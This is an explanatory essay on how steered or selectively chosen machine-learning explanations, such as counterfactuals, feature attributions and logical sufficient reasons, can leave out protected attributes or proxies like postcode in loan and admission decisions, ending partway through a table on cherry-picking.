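# User-steered AI explanations and the risk that they hide the real causes of a decision

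## What does it mean to choose an explanation, and why allow it?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, an interview or a benefit. Many of these models are black boxes: people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people usable explanations of such decisions. Some of its tools give everyone the same explanation. Others let the person asking choose what the explanation covers, such as only the factors an applicant can change, or everything except one factor. This choice is useful, but it also gives the provider (the organisation that runs the decision system and supplies its explanations) a way to leave out a cause it would rather not discuss with the decision subject (the person the decision is about).

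### One refusal, four explanations

A hypothetical bank scores each loan application and approves those that score zero or higher. The average applicant scores 24. One applicant, who wants to borrow $15,000, scores −10. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 15 points for her postcode, 12 for using 70% of her credit limit, 5 for the size of the loan and 4 for her income, and she gains 2 for her years in the same job. The bank rejects her application, and she asks why. Scores from real models rarely break down this neatly, but here we can use the breakdown to check each answer she might get.

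She might get a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the decision, such as "If you had used 30% of your credit limit, we would have approved the loan." (If 30% is the average, she recovers her 12 points and scores 2.) Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compute such statements by searching for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x and yields the wanted output. Their preferred distance is d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, which divides the size of the change in each feature k by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies across people. The choice of distance made a large difference on a set of law-school records, where a plain squared distance produced suggestions such as a grade average of −1.6, while the weighted distance left grades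 unchanged and altered the other inputs.

The bank could instead give a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it affected the decision. In this case, the attribution is the list above, with the postcode at the top. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for black boxes, where nobody can read the points off. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the inputs.

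A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the black box and shown as its explanation. For this bank, it might be one rule that refuses anyone who uses more than 60% of their limit and earns under $40,000. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the real model. A rule could match the bank's model in nine cases out of ten without including the postcode.

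Finally, suppose the bank had let a language model read the file and decide. The applicant could then ask the model for a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer. A typical reply would be "Your existing borrowing is high for your income." That reply is fluent and plausible, but it may not match the computation that produced the refusal. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually drove the decision.

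Three of these four answers omit the postcode, the factor most worth asking about. Race, sex and religion are protected attributes, which means that law or policy forbids basing a decision on them. The imaginary bank does not record race. But where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute, and a 15-point postcode penalty will fall mostly on one group.

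Steering means telling a system which factors, comparison or form its explanation should use or leave out. Suppression means leaving out a factor that changed the decision. With an average postcode, the applicant would have scored 5 and got her loan, so her postcode changed the decision. Her credit use changed it too. Any answer to her question that gives only one factor therefore suppresses another, and this can happen without bad intent.

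### Who steers, and what each party gains

An applicant who asks the bank to explain its decision using only factors she can change gets a shorter list to act on, but she loses the chance to object to the factors left out.

The provider's own employees have different reasons to choose an explanation. A loan officer may want only the factors that bear on risk, to get through the file, or may want to keep an awkward subject out of a conversation with a customer. The provider also has reasons to disclose little. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists some legitimate ones, such as protecting trade secrets and making the model harder to game. It also points out that whoever picks the features to disclose gains power over the person who reads them. For example, a lender could explain what an applicant would need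 for a loan at one particular interest rate, and pick the rate that earns the lender most. A provider can go further and cherry-pick, by reporting an explanation that is not the best one under its own ranking rule, or fairwash, by using explanations to make an unfair model appear fair.

An auditor, who checks the system for a regulator, a court or the provider itself, mostly wants to see only the protected attributes and their proxies, the reverse of the applicant's selection. Leaving out the other features gives the auditor less to read. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which loan officers rank features by their importance for risk, auditors pick features that could make a prediction unfair (such as zip codes and other correlates of race), and loan applicants pick features they could change.

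People can make the same request for different reasons, and the wording the software receives does not show which reason is behind it. An applicant might ask it to "leave out the postcode" because they are not going to move house, and an auditor might ask in order to see what the remaining factors do. A manager who expects a discrimination complaint might ask in order to hide the postcode's influence on the decision.

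### The case for steering

A complete account of a decision is too long to use, so somebody has to select what to include. The law-school model that Wachter and colleagues built takes only three inputs but has 941 weights and 40 interacting neurons, while people can hold roughly seven items in working memory. The image-recognition networks they had in mind in 2017 had more than ten million parameters. Listing inputs instead of weights makes an explanation shorter, but it can still be too long. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a pilot study with a loan task that has 104 attributes, and applicants are unlikely to want a letter with 104 reasons. Barocas and colleagues note that American lenders in practice give at most four.

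People routinely choose which causes to mention when they explain things to each other. Lai and colleagues review the psychology and find that these choices follow fairly stable habits. Speakers favour abnormal causes over ordinary ones, so an account of a car crash will mention the sudden lane change but not that everyone was driving at 75 miles an hour. They also favour deliberate acts, things that someone could have controlled, and causes they think are relevant to the listener. An explanation that ignores all of these preferences is more complete than almost any human explanation, and people find it hard to follow.

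There is also decent evidence that applicants want to choose for themselves. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that gives a rejected loan applicant several plans for getting approval and lets the applicant specify how hard each feature would be to change and how far it may change. In the study, 41 online workers imagined themselves as rejected applicants and looked for a plan they liked. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose a default plan. The chosen plans mostly changed features such as the loan amount, credit score and credit use, and none involved the number of past bankruptcies or length of employment. People also disagreed about what they could change. Six chosen plans treated the loan amount as very easy to change, while nine treated it as impossible to change. The study had no control group and its participants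 only imagined needing a loan, but a provider probably could not have guessed their settings in advance.

Outside lending, the evidence is more limited. For *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) ran focus groups with 30 people, all aged 35 or under, about shopping, housing and film recommendations. Participants asked for tailored, non-technical explanations with more detail on demand.

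Probably the strongest reason to let the applicant choose, though, is that the provider will otherwise choose for her. Barocas and colleagues argue that to choose well, a lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans, since these determine which changes are easy for her. They add that collecting this information to support her autonomy would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. Letting her state her own constraints avoids much of the problem, although she may not be able to put all of them into words.

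### What a filter for changeable factors removes

GAM Coach works on additive models, in which each feature contributes its own points to a total (plus some points for pairs of features), much as in the imaginary bank. The software divides each feature's range into bins and assigns a penalty to moving the applicant from her current bin to another. It then searches for the set of moves with the lowest total penalty that earns enough points for approval. If the applicant marks a feature as "very easy" to change, its penalty is multiplied by 0.1, and if she marks it "very hard", by 10. Marking it "impossible" removes the feature's variables from the optimization problem.

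When someone asks for changeable factors only, the search keeps every locked feature at its real value, so any plan it returns can change only the features left open. Race and sex are locked for practically everyone, and so is age, because no one can change it on request. No plan can include these features, whether they contributed nothing to the refusal or caused all of it, because the filter selects features by whether a person can change them, not by how much they affected the decision. This happens even if no one at the bank intends to hide them.

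In the law-school example, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted score. For the three white students, the answer was a different test score. For the two black students, it was a different test score "and you were 'white'". Any filter that allows only changeable factors to vary would hold race fixed and remove those last words, while leaving the network unchanged. The two black students would instead learn that they need an even better test score, or better grades. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that, although a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

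The same thing happens at the imaginary bank. With the postcode locked, the applicant gets advice that works, which is to bring her credit use down to 30%. But she would be making up for a penalty based on where she lives, and she will come away thinking that her borrowing was the problem. Barocas and colleagues worry that an explanation built around the easiest changes can conceal that a decision depended on something like race, and can persuade people that they controlled the outcome when they did not.

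A filter's effect on a proxy such as postcode is harder to predict than its effect on a protected attribute, since some people can move house or change jobs. Whether postcode stays in the explanation depends on who sets the filter.

Wang and colleagues describe a scenario that shows how easily a user can hide a possible problem with a model from himself. A county manager whose application for a federal grant has failed receives a plan that involves lowering the share of residents over 65. He doesn't understand why age should affect funding, and he can't change it, so he marks the feature as impossible. The next five plans don't change that feature. His request has removed the only clue in the plans that the model might be using something odd, even though he had the most reason to investigate it.

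The feature itself stays on the screen, though, and he can drag a slider to see how it affects the score. Thirty-two of the 41 online workers tried out hypothetical values although the task did not require it, and about 60% of the features they tried were not in the plan they were shown. Seven reported patterns that seemed wrong to them, such as a plan in which asking for $13 more would secure approval. It seems that people want a plan they can carry out and that many also want to explore the parts of the model that the plan leaves out. A tool can allow both if the filter applies only to the plan, not to everything the user can see.

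### Asking in plain language

Sliders suit people who know what they are looking for, while conversational tools let users make requests in ordinary words. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known research system, TalkToModel, which was built for models that work on tables of data. A language model translates the user's sentence into a small programming language with a fixed set of operations, including filtering the data, changing a value, listing the top k features, ranking a single feature and generating counterfactuals. For instance, a question about the three most important features for people over 35 becomes a filter on age followed by a request for the top three. The software runs the operations and puts the results into prewritten templates, so the language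 model never composes the reasons itself.

Unless the user names a method, TalkToModel selects an explanation out of the user's sight. It computes several attributions (SHAP, and LIME with different settings), perturbs the features that each one ranks highest, and keeps the attribution whose top features change the prediction most. This is a sensible default that favours faithfulness, but a user who asks for a particular method overrides it.

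In a test with 45 healthcare workers, participants correctly answered 92% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66% of those they completed with a conventional dashboard. But on three sets of test questions, the best language model translated only 64% to 77% of the questions into exactly the intended program. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better.

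A TalkToModel user can ask for the top three features, and so drop the fourth, but none of the listed operations excludes a feature by name. They therefore can't express a request like "Explain this refusal without the postcode." A chatbot that writes its own sentences can follow such a request.

Conversation also makes explanations more persuasive, which may not be a good thing. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some used a dashboard, and others used one of three chat interfaces, one of which ran on GPT-4. People agreed with the AI in 74% of final decisions without an explanation and in 85 to 89% with any of the interfaces. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept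 their answer an average of 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. The GPT-4 chatbot's users also did worst at identifying which features the model relied on. The study did not remove anything from the explanations, but people who give up a correct answer this readily seem unlikely to notice a missing factor.

### The Selective Explanations experiments

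Lai and colleagues ran the most direct test of how selecting explanations affects the people who receive them. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. The researchers deliberately trained the model on only 200 reviews, so that it was right about 85% of the time, and used LIME to highlight the ten words that mattered most to each prediction. In an input phase, people looked at ten reviews and either picked the words they considered important (open-ended input) or said whether they agreed with the AI's highlighted words (critique). A second, much simpler model learned from these answers which words a person would consider relevant. In the main task, it turned the other highlighted words grey. Everyone judged 20 reviews in this task, and the AI was wrong on half of them.

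In the first experiment, with 118 participants, each person's own input shaped the explanations they saw. Selection had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or on over-reliance, meaning how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. If anything, the open-ended group did slightly worse. But everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and two of them accounted for a large share of the mistakes, so this result is weak evidence either way. The effects on opinion were clearer. People who gave input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, though the gain in understanding was borderline for the open-ended group. They also found the task more mentally demanding. Critique yielded about 52 relevant words per person, compared with 11 for open-ended input.

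The second experiment, with 161 participants, removed the input phase and greyed out words according to the majority view of the earlier critique group. Half of the participants saw randomly drawn reviews, and for them selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. Decisions still did not improve on the original fixed set of reviews. People again felt that they understood the AI better, but the extra workload and the gain in perceived usefulness both disappeared. The loss of that gain suggests that people had valued having a say more than they valued the greyed-out words.

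These are good results for selection, but it improved people's judgement partly by playing down the model's bad reasons. The model often went wrong by relying on words like "this" and "to", which have nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. Greying them out raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer, from 35.9% to 43.5% in the cases that the model got wrong. That helps someone who wants to know whether a review is positive, but someone checking whether a bank's model relies on postcodes needs to see the bad reasons. Participants also felt that they understood the model better, even though the display gave less prominence to what the model had actually used. Lai and colleagues measured that feeling with a single survey item and did not check it against the model.

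Neither experiment tested whether selection can hide an improper cause. Film reviews contain no protected attributes, the participants were making decisions rather than being subject to them, and they could still read the greyed-out words. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe a fundamental tension between selectivity and faithfulness. They recommend greying out content rather than deleting it where faithfulness matters, and leave it to later work to establish when a selective explanation omits something that people needed to know.

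## When is an explanation that leaves out a factor still true?

If a model works by yes-or-no rules, logic can determine which factors an explanation can truthfully leave out. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) developed the theory in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, using an imaginary college as an example. The college admits an applicant who passed the entrance exam (E) and meets at least one of four conditions: she has applied before (not F, where F means a first-time applicant), has high grades (G), has work experience (W) or comes from a rich hometown (R). In symbols, the rule is E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R). Hometown is the protected feature.

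A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of her, and includes no unnecessary facts. "She passed the exam and has high grades" is a sufficient reason for admission. "She passed the exam" is not, because the college refuses some people who passed. If we add her work experience to the exam and grades, the result isn't a sufficient reason either, because the guarantee holds without it. The complete reason for a decision is all of its sufficient reasons joined by "or".

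A decision is biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes, here "admit" and "refuse") is biased if it would make a biased decision about at least one possible applicant.

### Three applicants

Susan, Maria and Dana are first-time applicants who passed the exam and have no work experience. They differ only in their grades and hometowns.

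| | Susan | Maria | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades | yes | no | no |
| Rich hometown | yes | yes | no |
| Decision | admitted | admitted | refused |
| Sufficient reasons | exam and grades; exam and hometown | exam and hometown | first application, low grades, no work experience and no rich hometown, all together |
| Minimal changes that reverse the decision | exam; grades and hometown together | exam; hometown | first application; grades; work experience; hometown |
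| Is the decision biased? | no | yes | yes |

Suppose each of them asks for an explanation that leaves out hometown. The college can truthfully tell Susan that passing the exam with high grades was enough, and it would have been enough wherever she came from. The omission isn't suppression, since her hometown did not change the decision. But the college does use hometowns, and the explanation Susan receives gives no sign of this.

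The college has no such answer for Maria. It can tell her that she passed the exam, but Dana also passed and didn't get in. An honest system would have to reply that it cannot give a sufficient reason without including Maria's hometown.

Dana's refusal has only one sufficient reason, and it includes her hometown. But if she asks what would have changed the decision, the college can reply, "If your grades had been high, we would have admitted you." This answer is true and involves a single change, but it leaves out her hometown. A filter for changeable factors would keep this answer and remove the one about her hometown, so Dana would never learn that someone from a richer town got in with exactly the same record.

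### What the theorems guarantee

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased if and only if every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, and the decision stands. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the applicant's unprotected features cannot guarantee the decision by themselves; otherwise, they could be trimmed down to a sufficient reason with no protected feature. So some change to the protected features alone must reverse the decision. A request for a sufficient reason without any protected features therefore has a truthful answer exactly when the decision is unbiased.

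This holds only if the request covers all the protected features at once. Another college in the paper admits people with high grades who also meet at least one of three conditions, which are passing the exam, being male and coming from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are both protected. Suppose a man from a rich hometown has high grades but failed the exam. If he asks the college to leave out his sex, it can truthfully cite his grades and hometown. If he asks it to leave out his hometown, it can truthfully cite his grades and sex. The decision is still biased, since a woman from an ordinary hometown with the same grades and exam result would be refused.

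The theorem about classifiers needs less evidence. A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Susan's own admission is unbiased, but "exam and hometown" is one of her sufficient reasons, so the classifier is biased. A sufficient reason contains nothing superfluous, so passing the exam alone would not guarantee admission. There must then be two people who both passed the exam, differ only in hometown and get different decisions, as Maria and Dana do.

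### One reason and the complete reason

Susan's own admission was fair, but she could use it to prove that the college is biased if she saw the complete reason for it, which is that she passed the exam and either has high grades or comes from a rich hometown. The single reason "exam and grades" would not prove the bias, because it would also be true at a college that ignored hometowns.

Darwiche and Hirth define "because" to reflect this difference. On their definition, the college admits someone because of X only if X is the complete reason. So it can truthfully tell Susan that her exam and grades together were one reason for her admission, but not that it admitted her *because* of them. Susan can also find the hidden factor by asking whether she would have got in with low grades. The true answer is yes, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

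A provider has more choice of explanations for some people than for others. Darwiche and Hirth also discuss a more complicated admission rule, under which an applicant, Robin, has five sufficient reasons, three of which include hometown. The college could give Robin either of the two that leave it out. Scott, who differs from Robin only in having applied before, has four sufficient reasons, all of which include hometown.

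Even complete reasons don't always reveal a biased classifier. The original rule has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible applicants, and only two of them, Maria and Dana, get a biased decision. An auditor who changed each applicant's hometown in turn would find bias in only those two cases. Hometown appears in ten of the 32 complete reasons, so an auditor can't conclude that the classifier is unbiased just because one complete reason omits hometown. Darwiche and Marquis (2021) address this problem in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* with a logical operation on the classifier's formula that picks out every biased decision the classifier could make.

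### Why counterfactuals leave more room for omission

A change can reverse a decision only if it disturbs every sufficient reason, since any reason left intact would keep the decision in place. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, explains that every minimal set of changes that reverses the decision shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason.

This relation determines when a provider can truthfully leave out hometown. A sufficient reason without hometown exists unless changing the hometown alone would reverse the decision. A minimal counterfactual without hometown exists unless the hometown alone guarantees the decision. The second exception is much rarer. It would apply to Dana only if the college refused everyone from an ordinary hometown, whatever their grades or experience. Few organisations use a protected attribute so crudely, so a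 provider can nearly always keep one out of a counterfactual.

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, give a lending example with the same structure. A lender refuses a loan to Alice, who has a job but owns no property. The sufficient reason is that she is a woman and owns no property. Two explanations are therefore true: "If you owned property, we would have approved the loan" and "If you were a man, we would have approved the loan." Liu and Lorini call the property version the actionable one and observe that Alice could instead allege bias, which would be hard to do if she heard only that version. They also prove that a decision is biased exactly when some minimal set of changes that would reverse it consists only of protected features. Every biased decision therefore has a counterfactual that exposes the bias, but nothing requires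 the lender to give it.

A list of all the minimal counterfactuals would solve the problem. Marques-Silva shows that a feature appears in some minimal counterfactual if and only if it appears in some sufficient reason, so the full list covers the same features as the complete reason. A list of only the nearest counterfactuals can cover fewer. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) studies this kind of list, which follows a standard philosophical account of "if" statements and joins all the alternatives that need the fewest changes. For Dana it would be "if you had applied before, or had high grades, or had work experience, or came from a rich hometown". For Susan it would contain only the exam, because reversing her admission through grades and hometown takes two changes. But if there is only one protected feature and the decision is biased, the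 list always includes that feature, since no alternative can be nearer than a single change.

### Influence that does not reverse the decision

The theory covers only whether a factor can change the outcome, not how much influence it has. Suppose that, for the imaginary bank in the previous section, each feature can take either the applicant's own value or the average applicant's. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is then her postcode, which lost her 15 points, together with her credit use, which lost her 12. This reason leaves out loan size and income, which together lost her nine points, and it doesn't show that the postcode mattered more than the credit use.

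Now suppose her postcode lowers her score by nine points and her credit use lowers it by 18. Her score is still −10. With an average postcode she would score −1, and the bank would still refuse her. Even if we treat the postcode as protected, this decision counts as unbiased, and the bank can truthfully give her credit use, loan size and income as a sufficient reason. Yet the postcode lowered her score as much as loan size and income combined, and it could easily change the decision for the next applicant.

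*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes one graded measure, the same-decision probability. This is the probability that a decision would stay the same after the decision-maker learned some further facts, such as the results of two medical tests. It does not measure how much each factor contributed to the decision. To learn that, the applicant would need a feature attribution.

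### The cost of finding every reason

A single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. Instead of listing them, Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason as a compact formula, in time proportional to the size of the classifier, and can check it for bias just as quickly. This requires first translating the classifier into a suitable logical circuit. Researchers have done this for some Bayesian networks and neural networks, but nothing guarantees that it will work for a large model. A language model that reads a loan file in free text has no fixed list of features to start from.

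Limits on computing also push providers towards counterfactuals. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) covers decision trees and several related kinds of model. When all the features are yes-or-no, its method lists every shortest counterfactual in time that grows only moderately with the length of the list. Finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard for the same models, although the paper's algorithm for it ran fairly fast in tests. For tree ensembles and neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues could efficiently compute individual counterfactuals that guarantee a different outcome, but they note that listing all the nearest ones takes a lot of computation and is sometimes infeasible. A provider with limited computing resources will therefore tend to offer one counterfactual, the form of explanation that most easily leaves out a protected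 feature.

Checking a single decision for bias takes much less work than any of this. An auditor with access to the model can change the protected inputs and see whether the output changes. This works only if the model takes protected inputs, and many models don't.

### Proxies

Hometown counts as protected in the college example only because Darwiche and Hirth put it on the list. Their theory works with any list but doesn't determine what belongs on it. A model without race or sex among its inputs can still use proxies for them, such as postcode in the bank example. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies like postcode from complex ones, where several features together are linked to the protected attribute.

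In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) show how an explanation can fail to reveal a complex proxy. They trained a small neural network on a simplified set of German credit records. The network rates a man called Yahya as a good risk, and his sufficient reason consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his plan to buy a car and his single status. Gender is absent, so the decision looks unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's test. But the records contain no single women who wanted a loan for a car, so the explanation fits only men.

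Sonna and Grastien prove that when such a perfect proxy exists, two models can make identical decisions about every real person even though only one is biased by the standard definition. The models differ only in how they would treat someone who cannot exist, such as a female copy of Yahya. The standard test depends on that decision, although it affects nobody. Sonna and Grastien therefore also count an explanation as discriminatory if it omits the protected feature but fits only people who share the same value of that feature.

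Sonna and Grastien judge Yahya's decision fair because women with a matching explanation get the same rating. So a proxy in an explanation is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove unfair treatment. In their example, they also wrongly treat a single woman buying a car as impossible because one dataset contains no such case.

*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of an adoption agency that approves a couple if the child is of the same race as both of them, or if the child matches neither of them but they match each other. The example assumes that the agency may compare the child's race with each parent's but may not hold a mixed-race relationship against a couple. One approved couple asks why, and the agency answers, "The child is of the same race as both of you." That guarantees approval and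 uses only permitted facts. But it follows logically from the combinations that can occur that the agency approves every same-race couple and no mixed-race couple. Cooper and Bousdira would reject the agency's answer, because "You are of the same race as each other" also guarantees approval and covers more cases. Their test detects the omission but requires a harder computation than changing the protected features.

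Neither method handles an ordinary postcode, which is evidence of a person's race but doesn't determine it. Cooper and Bousdira describe their strict constraints as a special case of correlation, and leave the general problem for later. Protecting every related feature wouldn't solve the problem either. Cooper and Bousdira point out that only employed people can be on maternity leave, which ties employment to a protected feature, but it would be odd to protect employment for that reason. With a long enough list of protected features, almost every decision would count as biased, and the college could hardly ever meet a request to leave those features out.

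### True statements and true beliefs

Even where the logic works, we can use it only to check whether a statement is true, and a true statement can leave someone with a false belief. If Dana hears that high grades would have got her in, she will probably conclude that her grades were the problem and that the college treats everyone with her record the same. Maria's admission shows that this is wrong. An omission is misleading if it leaves the listener with a false belief that the missing factor would have corrected.

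By that standard, an explanation can be adequate for one question and misleading for another. Susan can rightly conclude from "exam and grades" that her hometown did not decide her case. But if she, or an auditor who reads her letter, concludes that the college ignores hometowns, the omission has misled them. The difference between "one reason" and "because" is unlikely to help much, since few applicants would notice it.

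Experiments can test what people conclude from an explanation. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether borrowers would repay their loans on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each borrower's gender. Others saw the borrower's university instead, with attendance at a women's college serving as a proxy for gender. Some also saw a chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. The charts helped people notice the bias when they included gender, but not when they included university instead. In both cases, the charts made people more likely to go along with the biased predictions.

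Participants who saw the university recognised the unfairness more often once the researchers told them both that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. For those who also had the charts, part of this information was enough. They also began to make more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. These participants stood in for loan officers, and applicants might read an explanation of their own refusal more suspiciously. Still, the result suggests that adding "your postcode" to the imaginary bank's refusal letter would not be enough, because the applicant would also need to know how strongly postcodes in her area are linked to race.

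## How can choosing among valid explanations hide a cause?

The previous section treated a decision as having a fixed set of true explanations, which somebody with enough computing power could list. In practice, a provider usually runs one explanation program and gets one answer. Another program, other settings or a second run would often have given a different answer. This is called the disagreement problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced the term and reported interviews with data scientists, 84% of whom ran into the problem in their daily work. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) note in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that most developers resolve these disagreements by personal preference or some other rule of thumb.

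Disagreement among explanations does little harm when everyone wants the same thing. An engineer debugging a model can read five explanations and learn something from each. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast such cooperative settings with adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a reason to pick the explanation that gives her the least to contest. Bordt and colleagues also argue that she can't demand the one true explanation, because a black box doesn't have one. This is a fair description of what the usual tools can deliver for a large model, but it goes too far for the small rule-based models in the previous section, which have a well-defined complete reason.

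### Three ways to get a different answer

A provider can get a more convenient explanation without changing the model or the data. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to do this: switch to another explanation method, change the method's settings, or rerun the same method until it gives an explanation the provider prefers.

They illustrate switching with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. Ten counterfactual programs searched for changes that would get this person approved. One changed only the bank-account entry, another changed only the entry for other investments, a third changed all 14 features, including sex, and a fourth found nothing. A lender that sent some people a counterfactual and others a bar chart might attract attention, but letters based on different counterfactual programs look much the same.

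Settings within a single program can also hide a cause. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, accepts a list of the features that may appear in an explanation. If a lender leaves sex off that list, none of its letters will mention sex. A lender could use the same setting to limit explanations to factors that applicants can change, so no one can infer the lender's motives from the setting alone. Other settings affect the content less obviously. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that grouping ages into bands, or encoding race in a particular way, changes how important SHAP makes those features look, and they warn that someone could use this to obscure discrimination.

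Running the program again can give a different explanation because many methods rely on random sampling. Exact SHAP values require the model's output for every combination of features, so the software usually estimates them. It also compares the applicant with a sample of other people, often about 100. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and drew new samples. In one German loan case, the top three features were loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

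That case is extreme. With the same type of neural network on the same German data, the leading feature kept its place in about 96% of runs. But on a larger lending dataset called Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagreed about the leading feature 42.9% of the time, and a better sampling method only reduced this to 32%. Reruns probably can't hide a cause that scores far higher than the others, since the reshuffling seems to happen mostly among features with similar scores. But when several features matter about equally, reruns could easily move a postcode from first place to fourth, and a lender that gives only three reasons would then leave it out.

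### How often a provider can avoid a feature

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom a provider gains by switching between explanation methods. They trained two models on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 decisions per model with ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchors, for a total of 192,000 explanations. On average, 99.6% of the features for a decision were missing from at least one of its ten counterfactuals. A provider with all ten methods could therefore keep almost any feature out of almost any explanation. Getting a chosen feature into an explanation was harder, and worked for 62 to 63% of features.

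The 99.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because short explanations leave out most features anyway. The method with the shortest counterfactuals changed only about 15% of the features on average, so it left out about 85% without any switching. The 99.6% is also an average over all features, including those that are not sensitive or had no effect on the decision. Still, it is consistent with the previous section, where a provider could nearly always find a true counterfactual without the protected feature. On Adult, a set of US census records that includes race and sex, the figure was 100% for both models.

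In an example from Brughmans and colleagues, the model predicted that a 26-year-old widow in the Adult data earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual for her. Two of the counterfactuals changed her sex, four changed her race, and three changed neither. If this had been a loan decision, a lender worried about a discrimination complaint could have chosen any of those three as its explanation.

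The four race changes are weak evidence against the model, though. Two methods changed only her capital gains, raising them to $8,614. Two of the four counterfactuals that changed her race also included that gain, so the change of race was unnecessary. Some methods copy a real person's values from the data, including race. Switching methods can therefore add a factor that made no difference to the decision, as well as remove one that affected it.

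### What the provider gains

Hiding discrimination is the best-studied motive, but Goethals and colleagues list several others. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that blames human error. A campaigner for stricter immigration rules could publish a model's predictions about integration and mention language skills and employment but not government support. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have got her an interview, and show her an advertisement for a Python course.

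In one of their scenarios, the model treats older and younger applicants alike, but the employer would rather not hire older people. The employer gives younger applicants advice they can easily follow and older ones advice that is nearly impossible to follow, so the explanations help only the younger group to succeed next time. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this.

These scenarios are imagined, not documented. The motives can also be good, for example if a provider avoids explanations that would reinforce a stereotype. Each explanation in these scenarios is technically correct, so checking whether it is true will not reveal that it was selected. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists cherry-picking as a separate flaw from unfaithfulness.

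### A definition of cherry-picking

To say that a provider picked the wrong explanation, we need to know which one it should have given. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the provider's own rule to determine this. The provider has a set of models F and a set of explanation methods A. Running every method on every model for an applicant x gives the set of available explanations, E(x). A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, for instance by how few features it changes, and a fixed tie-breaking rule turns the scores into a strict ranking. The provider has cherry-picked if it gives an explanation e with rank(e) > 1, meaning that another explanation in E(x) ranks higher.

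Each random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, counts as a separate method. F can also contain several models, so a provider that trains many similar models has more explanations to choose from.

In their main example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. The lender's software finds five sets of changes that would get her approved.

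| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Scaled distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | man | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | woman | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
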